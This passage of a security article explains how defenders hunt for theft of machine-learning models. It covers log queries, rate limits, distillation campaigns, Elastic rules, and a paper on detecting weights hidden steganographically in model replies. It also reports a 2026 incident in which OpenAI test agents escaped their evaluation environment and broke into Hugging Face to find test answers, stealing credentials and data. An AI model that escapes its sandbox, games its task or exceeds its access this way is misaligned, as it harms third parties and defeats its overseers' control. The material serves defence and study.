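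Suppose Tarnside uses SageMaker, has the right logs and runs the query over 30 days of them. The query returns 46 matches. An inventory program accounts for 30, one each night, because it lists the models, checks the storage settings and reads its own configuration file. Data scientists account for 15. The remaining match is for a data scientist's account, used from an address that no one at Tarnside has used before.

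Most of the innocent matches arise because the query, as Hawkins describes it, counts a GetObject read of any file. It therefore matches a data scientist who looks up the fraud model and then opens a spreadsheet of test results. The hunter can require that the file belong to the model the account has just looked up. CloudTrail records the model's name in one event and the file's path in the other, so she needs a list that matches names to paths, which she can build from SageMaker's records. The added requirement would remove the 30 matches from the inventory program and perhaps half of those from data scientists.

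She first puts the events in the remaining match in order. The account listed every model at 2:10 a.m., requested the details of twelve and read twelve files within four minutes. A person comparing models might open two or three and pause between them. A deployment program might work this fast, but it would normally fetch one model and run from Tarnside's cloud.

Next she identifies the credential. If the events came from a long-lived key, she searches the company's repositories and notebooks for it, since a published key would explain how a stranger got in. She telephones the data scientist rather than emailing, because an intruder who controls the account may be able to read the data scientist's email. If the data scientist was asleep at the time of the events, the incident response team revokes the key and looks up everything else the intruder has read with it since it was first used from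 the unknown address, because the twelve models may be the smaller part of the theft.

Some thefts won't match this search. The data scientist who leaves for a competitor already knows where the fraud model is and doesn't need to list anything. An intruder may find the path with one stolen account and then read the file with the training jobs' key, so the listing and the download appear under different identities. The IP address of a home or mobile connection can also change between the two steps. A direct search for unusual readers of the released models covers these cases better, so Tarnside needs both searches.

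In Hawkins's own test, the query found the account he had used. He reports no false matches, but he doesn't describe running the query on a busy company's logs. In his slides, he calls himself an offensive specialist, not a detection engineer or data scientist, which is a good reason to treat the query as a starting point.

He also published a version for poisoning, which adds PutObject, the event for writing a file. His Azure ML poisoning query combines storage reads and writes with records of people looking up models and their storage locations. It joins these by subscription and resource group, which Azure customers use to organise their resources, so it might match one person's lookup with a colleague's storage activity in the same group. An analyst would have to check that the same person did both.

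### Searching MLflow's logs

MLflow needs a different approach because companies often run the server themselves. Hawkins gives logging options for Gunicorn, a web server program, which produce a text file with a line for each request. He suggests three searches of that file.

One search looks for the word "mlokit", because MLOKit includes its own name in its requests by default. h4wkst3r gives the full name, which ends in a fixed string of 32 characters. No legitimate program at Tarnside should use this name, so the search produces almost no false matches. But it would miss an intruder using any other program, which would leave a different name. The search is most useful for confirming that the log recorded a red team's exercise.

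The other two find requests that search the list of model versions and requests that fetch an artefact, whatever program sent them. An intruder has to make requests like these to copy a model through the server, but so does any data scientist who opens the registry page or downloads a chart from last week's experiment. At Tarnside, these searches might return thousands of lines a day.

A hunter might compare the number of different models each account fetched today with its daily average over the past month, and look first at accounts that searched the whole registry shortly before fetching. She should also separate model files from charts and tables, because MLflow stores them all as artefacts. If the MLflow server sits behind a proxy, every request may appear to come from the proxy's address, and she would need the proxy's log as well.

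MLflow's web page and Python library may use different requests to download a file. Some companies also let the library read directly from cloud storage, in which case the MLflow server doesn't log the download. The simplest check is to download a test model by each route Tarnside allows and see which log records it.

### How long a model takes to copy

The size of a model determines how much time defenders have. The calculation is

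time = number of weights × bytes per weight × 8 / speed in bits per second.

The weights of a language model, also called parameters, usually take up 2 bytes each, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Copying the model takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or about 31 hours at 10 megabits per second.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
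|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnside's fraud model | 40 megabytes | 0.3 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 70 billion weights at half a byte each | 35 gigabytes | 4.7 minutes | 7.8 hours |
| 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

The half-byte version is the same model with less precise numbers. Companies often make one because it runs on cheaper machines and loses only some accuracy. If it is in the artefact store with the original, a thief can take it in a quarter of the time. Defenders should therefore base their calculation on the smallest copy still worth stealing.

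For the same reason, the files a company needs to protect may be small if it has adapted someone else's language model. The large model might already be public, and the adapter that makes it valuable could be a few hundred megabytes. Transferring a 200-megabyte adapter at 10 megabits per second takes under three minutes.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A company can use this arithmetic defensively by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If Tarnside had a 70-billion-parameter model behind a limit of 10 megabits per second, and an alert went off after two hours of steady transfer, the thief would have 9 gigabytes, or about 6% of the file. That fragment won't normally run as a model. Outbound limits protect large models much better than they protect data, because 6% of a customer table is still a usable list of customers.

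The limit has to apply to the machines' combined outbound traffic. If each of ten machines may send 10 megabits per second, together they can send the model in about three hours. The limit also has to allow legitimate traffic. A chatbot that returns 1,000 answers a second at 2 kilobytes each needs 16 megabits per second, more than the total limit in this example. Tarnside could send answers through a separate gateway that forwards only text of a limited length, and keep the strict limit on all other traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights.

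A limit of 31 hours gives little protection over a three-day weekend if nobody reads alerts until Tuesday. Analysts should also add up outgoing data over weeks, because a steady 1 megabit per second would move 140 gigabytes in 13 days without approaching the limit.

A limit on Tarnside's own network does not stop a thief who uses a leaked key to download straight from Amazon. Hawkins recommends restricting which network addresses can reach the storage behind a registry. The thief would then have to take the model out through a machine that Tarnside controls, where the limit applies. Hawkins also recommends deleting old artefacts, but this would conflict with the Tarnside data scientists' habit of repeating earlier experiments.

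Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said the company limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights, and that its systems can block traffic when unusual use suggests a theft. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until an intruder would struggle to finish copying a model before someone noticed. The announcement didn't give the speed limit. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported a related measure at OpenAI, which blocked connections to the internet unless staff had approved them. A company can combine that kind of rule, which controls where data can go, with a speed limit, which controls how much can leave before anyone reacts.

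No practical speed limit would protect the 40-megabyte fraud model. Making the copy take an hour would require a limit of less than 0.1 megabits per second, about the speed of an old telephone modem. Tarnside has to rely on allowing transfers only to approved destinations and on knowing who reads the file.

### Linwei Ding and the documents from Google

An employee can take files out through an ordinary laptop, as former Google engineer Linwei Ding did. The files were documents about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* doesn't mention weights among the stolen secrets, but the case is still useful here because the trial made public an unusual amount of detail about the copying and Google's response.

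Ding joined Google in 2019, and his work gave him access to the documents. According to The Wire China, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal site into the notes program on his company laptop. On 21 May 2022, he turned 129 notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. Further uploads over the next two months brought the total to nearly 600 documents.

Google had data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing files for confidential material. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* says the engineer evaded it by copying material into notes and PDFs. Google also logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, according to the indictment as reported in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. A search of those logs for large uploads to personal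 accounts would have found the evidence, but the transfers didn't set off an alarm.

Google's security staff became suspicious in early December 2023, after Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. The Wire China reports that some of the files contained information about employees, which made the staff suspect that he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December, by which time he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

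Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google received a tip that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. Investigators reviewed the activity logs from his laptop only after this tip, and found hundreds of uploaded files, many with names that matched Google's codenames for its chips. According to TechTarget, Google locked the laptop remotely and learned from surveillance cameras that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

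The tip came about 19 months after the first upload. The investigator in December had a lead, and searching the same account's earlier uploads would probably have exposed the rest. A blue team should do that search before it closes any case of unauthorised copying, since the first batch noticed may not be the first one taken. If Tarnside found a data scientist uploading one old test model to a private drive, it should check her transfers for at least the past year, which requires logs from both her laptop and the artefact store.

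Ding's lawyers said the notes were personal records of his work. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge left the trade secret convictions in place in August but threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't establish that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

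On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

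## Theft of a model through its answers

Ding and the intruders at Tarnside all copied files, but a thief can also take a model without downloading anything from the artefact store. He can send the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. A thief who controls the server that runs a language model can also hide pieces of the weights in its replies to ordinary users. In both cases the artefact store's log shows only the serving endpoint loading its model as usual, so a hunter needs records of the questions and answers.

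### Solving for the weights

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that for simple models this takes little more than school algebra. Suppose Tarnside's fraud model were a logistic regression, which multiplies each of its 300 inputs by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a score p between 0 and 1:

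log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀ + b

The thief chooses the inputs and sees the score, so each query gives him one equation. If the endpoint returns exact scores, 301 sufficiently different queries are enough to find all 301 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML with at most a few thousand queries each. Returning only a yes or no made the attack slower but didn't stop it.

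Tarnside's real model takes up 40 megabytes and must contain far more than 301 numbers, so the thief would have to train an imitation on invented purchases and the scores the model gives them. An intruder with the payment application's key sees those scores. A fraud ring that makes real purchases learns only whether each one went through, and it risks a card each time.

The payment application should request a score only when a customer buys something, so a hunter can compare the endpoint's log with the payment records and list the requests that match no purchase. Load tests and repeated requests after a network fault would explain some of these. The rest would be worth investigating, even if there were only a few hundred. The total number of requests is a poor clue, because if Tarnside scores 2 million purchases a day, 20,000 extra requests raise the total by only 1%.

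### Distillation and the campaigns reported in 2026

A large language model has billions of weights, too many to recover by solving equations, so imitators use distillation. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) describes it as using the outputs of a more advanced "teacher" model to improve a "student". AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised distillation from adversarial distillation.

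The student learns some of the teacher's skills without receiving its weights, and it may not need many examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to further train an Alibaba model. A company that watched only for millions of requests would miss a project of that size.

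The campaigns that laboratories reported in 2026 were much larger. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February that they had been victims, and that Google cited an attack with 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

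| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, through almost 25,000 accounts | Capabilities approaching those of the Mythos Preview model |

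The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day. Many honest customers send more than that. Some accounts were no doubt much busier than others, but a per-account usage limit would have had to be very low to stop the campaign.

Anthropic therefore looked for connections between accounts. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Prompts that looked harmless individually arrived tens of thousands of times in slightly different wording, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces training material for a reasoning model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

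Connecting the accounts is hard because the developers often bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the traffic from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. In Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic hasn't published the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

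On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models, including StepFun, Z.AI and the four companies that Anthropic had already named. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies said the companies spread requests across providers to avoid "single-point detection", according to Defense One (2026). ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) adds that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. A provider that sees only its own share of the traffic may notice nothing unusual, which is a good reason for providers to share information, as the agencies recommend.

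The agencies also suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This would be a bad policy for Tarnside, because altering the scores its endpoint sends to the payment application would let fraudulent purchases through or block real ones.

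None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that an earlier ministry statement, about Moonshot, denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that both countries do it widely.

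*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who said there was no evidence for the US claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company would have needed to do everything in 15 days, because Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. But Freifeld reports that the US government had already restricted a Fable model on 12 June, so Moonshot may have had an earlier chance to use one. This weakens Xia's argument but does not show that Moonshot used a Fable model earlier.

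The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models gained. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Using fraudulent accounts to get round those terms can fairly be called theft, but courts may not agree.

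### Two detection rules from Elastic

Elastic, whose software many companies use as a SIEM, publishes ready-made detection rules. One of them, *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025), covers Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. Every ten minutes, the rule checks audit events from the previous hour and raises an alert if one Azure resource has at least 100 "ListKey" events, or if any response has a recorded length of at least 1,000,000.

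Azure OpenAI customers can't download the weights, so the rule can't find file theft. The rule doesn't detect imitation either, because it ignores queries to the model. Judging by its name, a ListKey event records someone fetching the access keys that programs use to call the service, which a thief needs to do only once. The condition on length also makes little sense here, since a list of keys is short.

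The rule could catch a script that repeatedly collects keys. It would also catch a legitimate but badly written program that fetches the key before every request. The alert includes the resource but not the person, so an analyst would have to check the log to find out who was responsible. Tarnside would probably learn more from a rule that reported the first time any identity fetched a key.

Elastic lists authorised training, automated scripts, internal testing and scheduled model updates or backups as causes of false alarms. Customers don't back up OpenAI's weights, so part of this list seems to apply to another kind of model theft. Elastic says it used generative AI to write the investigation guide and then reviewed it.

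The second rule is more useful, and its documentation is more open about its limits. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting language models. It raises an alert when one identity makes at least 500 successful calls to one model within a short window. CloudTrail records these calls by default. The rule is meant to find the many similar questions that membership inference requires. Content filters don't catch these questions because each one is harmless by itself.

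Elastic states that the rule has no access to the model's confidence scores and that an attacker can avoid it by querying slowly or using several credentials. It also warns that chat applications, AI agents, document assistants and load tests will exceed any fixed threshold. If 50 Tarnside employees each asked the complaints assistant ten questions, its service identity would reach 500 calls.

| Activity | Azure OpenAI rule | Bedrock rule |
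|---|---|---|
| One stolen identity asks 100,000 questions in a day | No alert | Alert; it reaches 500 calls in about seven minutes |
| A thousand accounts each ask 26 questions a day | No alert | No alert |
| A script fetches access keys 100 times in an hour | Alert | No alert |
| A busy chat application does its normal work | No alert, unless it keeps fetching keys | False alert |

Even in the first case, what the thief takes may not belong to Tarnside. If Tarnside rents a standard model, an imitator is copying the supplier's work, and Tarnside's only loss is the bill. The rule protects Tarnside's own work if the company has adapted the model using its customers' letters. It may also detect someone reselling access through a stolen key, which was the main business of the attackers at Fireworks.

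Neither rule would have helped Anthropic's customers detect the 2026 campaigns, because those requests came through other accounts and only Anthropic and the companies that resell or host its models had the records.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

A company that runs a large language model on its own servers can limit outgoing traffic, as Anthropic does, but it still has to let the replies out. Suppose an intruder controls the server and an accomplice poses as a customer. Whenever the model could write either "big" or "large", the intruder makes the server send "big" if the next bit of the weights is a 0 and "large" if it is a 1. The accomplice collects the replies and gradually reconstructs the weights. This technique of hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

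*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking replies by running the same model again on a separate, trusted server. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the trusted server has the prompt, the reply and the seed, it can work out which token an honest server would have picked at each point.

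The researchers define what the check has to achieve through a security game:

1. A random string of n bits stands in for the weights, so that the attacker can't guess or compress it. The game also draws a random seed.
2. The attacker's program on the server sees the string and the seed and writes a reply.
3. A checker, called the warden, examines the reply and the seed. If it flags the reply, the attacker loses.
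4. Otherwise the accomplice tries to recover the entire string from the reply. The attacker wins only if every bit is right.

A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest reply with probability at most α and no attacker's probability of winning exceeds that of a blind guess, 2⁻ⁿ, by more than ε. In one version of the game, the accomplice also knows the seed. The researchers prove tighter limits, under further assumptions, for a version in which he doesn't.

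The limit on the leak comes from counting choices. If the warden would accept only one token at some point in the reply, the attacker can't send anything there. If it would accept two, he can send one bit, and in general he can send at most

log₂(number of tokens the warden would accept).

If the warden accepted every token in the vocabulary, each token could carry about 16 bits. The calculation covers every way of encoding the weights, so the researchers don't have to guess which one an attacker would choose.

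### Why the rerun doesn't match exactly

The warden has to accept more than one token at some points because even an uncompromised server can produce different tokens from the same input. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other users' requests it is handling, which slightly changes the token probabilities.

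The change usually makes no difference. But suppose the seed produces the random number 0.41203. In one run, "big" covers the range from 0 to 0.4121, so the model writes "big". In the next run, the range ends at 0.4120, so the model writes "large". Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. About 95% of the points in the replies had only one continuation, and most of the others had two. On their own machine, where they controlled the load, a Meta model had only one continuation at 99.8% of the points.

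The verification server reads the prompt and the recorded reply in one pass and checks each token given the words that actually came before it. If it generated a new reply instead, a single different word could make the rest completely different. Checking the recorded reply is also several times faster than generating text.

Each token gets a score that estimates how likely an honest run with that seed was to pick it. The warden compares the score with a threshold, which the company sets by running the check on honest traffic. Setting it at the 1st percentile of honest scores, for example, wrongly flags about 1% of honest tokens. A stricter threshold leaves the attacker fewer choices but flags more honest tokens.

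In tests on the largest model, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score, so the researchers added a second check on how highly the model had ranked the token before the random draw. A token with a bad score counts as "suspicious" if it was among the top eight, for instance, and "dangerous" otherwise. A suspicious token can then carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

### What the tests found

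Rinberg and colleagues tested four openly available models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the information the replies could otherwise have carried, so stealing the model would take more than 200 times as long. In the researchers' example, leaking a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

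The comparison somewhat overstates the check's benefit. An attacker who used all 16 bits per token would produce gibberish, which a much simpler filter would catch. If the attacker could hide 1 bit per token in text that read naturally, the check would impose the same absolute limit of about 0.08 bits per token (0.5% of 16), but this would slow the leak by a factor of around 12 rather than 200.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates for this result. The abstract has less than 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions has 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. The difference matters a great deal in practice. These are rates per token, so if errors were independent, a 500-token reply would contain at least one falsely flagged token

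1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

of the time at the higher rate, and about 5% of the time at the lower one. In either case a company with many users couldn't investigate every flagged reply. It would have to add up the flags by user, machine or period and look for an excess. Rinberg and colleagues leave that choice to the company because they don't know how an attacker would spread out the leak.

The company can check a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. But the warden may not flag a malicious reply in the sample, since a patient attacker can use only tokens that the warden accepts. In that case, the check limits how fast he can send data out but doesn't detect him.

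The guarantee depends on several assumptions that an intruder might try to break:

- The verification server is trustworthy, even though someone has taken over the main one.
- The logs contain every prompt, reply and seed, and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker can't predict which replies the company will check.
- The attacker can't send information in other ways, such as by varying the delay between words.
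- The attacker can't choose the seed, because the choice itself could carry a message.

The last point matters to anyone who builds such a system, because the paper's threat model lets outside users control seeds, but the researchers later recommend removing that control. They also say that an attacker might find prompts with unusually many acceptable tokens. They didn't test speculative decoding, a common method in which a small model drafts text for a larger one. Results were slightly worse with long prompts.

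The check doesn't stop distillation, because an imitator trains on the model's genuine replies. Rinberg and colleagues say distillation needs "an entirely different set of defenses", such as limits on each user's queries.

Slow leaks of this kind are a minor worry for a company with little traffic. Suppose Tarnside ran its own complaints assistant with a 200-megabyte adapter and sent 2,000 replies a day of 500 tokens each. An intruder would need 100 days to leak the adapter at 16 bits per token, and more than four years at 1 bit per token. The intruder would be much better off copying the file. A provider that sends out a terabyte of text a day has more reason to pay for a second server.

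### Hunting or abuse prevention

Most monitoring of queries is abuse prevention. A distiller may have a paid account and use the service as designed, but for a forbidden purpose. The provider decides whether he has broken its terms, and usually closes the account if he has. Anthropic has also made it harder to open education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often exploited.

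Some of it is threat hunting. An analyst might start with a new payment method shared by thirty accounts that no alert had flagged and ask what else the accounts have in common. Searching Tarnside's fraud endpoint for requests that match no purchase is also hunting, and such a request may mean that someone has stolen a key.

No published survey seems to cover which team usually owns the query logs. In its guide to the Azure rule, Elastic tells analysts to notify security operations, which suggests that someone else might see the alert first. At Tarnside, the data platform group would probably keep the endpoint's log to find slow responses and errors, and the payments team would keep the purchase records. The security operations centre would need both sets of records to compare them. It would also need to agree on who can switch off a stolen key, because doing so could stop every card payment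 until the payments team installed a new key.

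## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was noticed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and copied data from its production systems. The company's security software linked the signs of the intrusion but did not alert the staff on call. OpenAI, which had been running the agents, and Hugging Face later published long accounts of what each had noticed and when.

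OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when its test agents left their evaluation environment and went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face at first described the intruder as one autonomous system, but an independent investigation by Redwood Research found that about 700 agents had attacked the company. No human directed them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

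### Five days in July

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and published a technical timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, breaks the actions down by day.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's environment and setting up a way to pass commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
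| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and gaining control of several clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

The agents spent only about two and a half of these days inside Hugging Face, so its defenders could have seen at most about 12,700 of the actions.

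The agents got in through workers, the programs Hugging Face runs to open the datasets its users upload. On Saturday an agent uploaded a dataset whose settings made a worker return its local files, including credentials. Other datasets then made the workers run the agents' commands. OpenAI puts the number of affected workers at 41.

At 19:53 UTC the agents started a container that gave them full control of its host machine. At 21:23 they joined the company's private network with a key they had found. At 22:43 a stolen credential gave them administrator rights on several clusters, because someone had mistakenly put its account in a group with unlimited permissions. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one worker to controlling several clusters.

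The intruders read customer content only in five datasets that held solutions to security tests. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also read an internal database, but network records ruled out bulk copying from it. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* counts 56 actions that moved data out, or 0.3% of the total.

Some of the stolen data went into public datasets on Hugging Face. A hunter who looked only for transfers to unfamiliar outside addresses would have missed those copies. The better lead was a public dataset upload that the account's owner hadn't made.

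The security company HiddenLayer found two of these public stores during the incident. Its report *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes 544 files that the agents uploaded between 17:01 UTC on Saturday and 01:38 on Sunday. They included an Amazon credential that still worked when the agents posted it, so anyone who found it could have used it until it expired at 00:13. A company that finds its credentials in a public place has to consider whether a second intruder has used them too.

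### An alert that didn't page anyone

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security records, separating likely attacks from routine activity. Other programs first flag unusual events. The model then analyzes them together to assess whether they belong to one attack.

A service identity checking its permissions might look innocent on its own, but it looks less so if a container with access to the machine's disk starts on the same machine soon afterwards. Hugging Face says that linking signals in this way exposed the compromise.

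Besides linking signals, security software gives each alert a priority. A high-priority alert typically sends a message to the phone of whoever is on call, while a lower-priority one goes into a queue for the next working day. According to Hatagale, Hugging Face's software linked the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the priority or page the on-call team.

Accounts of this failure differ. noze says the signals were not correlated while the attack was running. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* agrees with Hatagale, and Hugging Face's statement of 16 July also supports that account. If the software failed to link the signals, other companies need better analysis. If it linked them but did not alert staff, they need to check their alert priorities and on-call settings, which is much cheaper.

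None of these accounts gives the time of the first alert. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access, so the first detection probably came on Saturday. That time on Monday was mid-morning in New York and mid-afternoon in Paris, which is consistent with staff returning to work, finding the alert and acting. Someone may also have seen the alert on Sunday and needed the rest of the time to shut the agents out.

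After the incident, Hugging Face said it had improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests that its weekend paging had not worked. But the improvement covers only signals that the software rates as high-severity, and in July it rated the alert too low, so weekend paging would not have helped unless the rating had also changed.

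Without the delay, a responder paged at 19:53 on Saturday, when the agents took over the first machine, would have had almost three hours to act before they gained administrator rights on several clusters. The agents then kept working for another 39 hours. By the end of Saturday they had carried out 71% of their recorded actions, but most of the work on source code and the internal network came later.

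Tarnside could check for the same fault in an afternoon by having its security operations centre list the alerts from the past three weekends, the priority of each, and when a person first opened it.

### Reconstructing the intrusion

An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 actions would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. A random sample of 100 actions would have a 73% chance of including none of the 56 that moved data out. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face says the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones.

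Hugging Face ran language-model agents over the whole action log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from misleading activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Responders first sent the records over the internet to commercial models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one.

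Hugging Face then installed GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and whoever runs it decides what to filter. Running it in-house also kept the attack records, and the credentials in them, inside the company.

The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they took, so a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the leaked secrets. The agents had also left their scrambling key in the logs, and the responders recovered about four times as many secrets once the new model had worked out the method. Revoking only the credentials found in the first search would have left three quarters of the leaked credentials working. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and began a wider replacement as a precaution, which is safer than relying on a list of secrets recovered from logs.

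Few companies could expect to reconstruct an intrusion this completely. Hugging Face used its own logs and also recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. A careful human thief would not normally leave a record of his commands where the victim could find it. Tech Trenches adds that Hugging Face's business is hosting models, and that it has the hardware and engineers to install one at short notice.

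Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident. Tarnside could test one by giving it the records from a solved case and comparing its timeline with the one the analysts wrote. Models can misread logs, so an analyst should still check the original log entries for any step that determines what the company tells customers.

The responders also had trouble deciding which machines were clean. The agents had scattered code from security tests across the systems, and it looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to a SANS Institute article by one of the post-mortem's writers, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding takes working time, but it does not require responders to identify every suspicious file correctly.

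### Traits of automated intruders

Elastic and the Cloud Security Alliance list traits in the records that suggested an automated intruder, though most of these traits also have ordinary causes. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* describes several of the traits from the responders' perspective.

| Trait in the records | Likely cause in an automated intruder | Ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
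| An action repeats after it has succeeded | Several agents work in parallel, or one has lost track of earlier steps | A scheduler retries a job because it missed the reply |
| A skilled step comes just before a malformed command | The agent has lost its context | An engineer pastes a working command and mistypes the next |
| Thousands of lines of incoherent text | A model writes its reasoning into commands or files | A chatbot under development writes to the same log |
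| Names of security tests | The agent is searching for answers to its task | A data scientist is evaluating a model |
| Encryption keys lie near the files they open | The agent takes little care to hide its work | Example keys in test code |

HiddenLayer's files show the agents repeating work. The agents ran one exploit against six identical containers within six minutes and got the same result each time. They wrote the same login procedure at least three times, and they guessed filenames in sequence when a single directory listing would have shown them all. HiddenLayer could not tell whether the repetition came from limited memory, machines that reset between runs, or many agents working at once.

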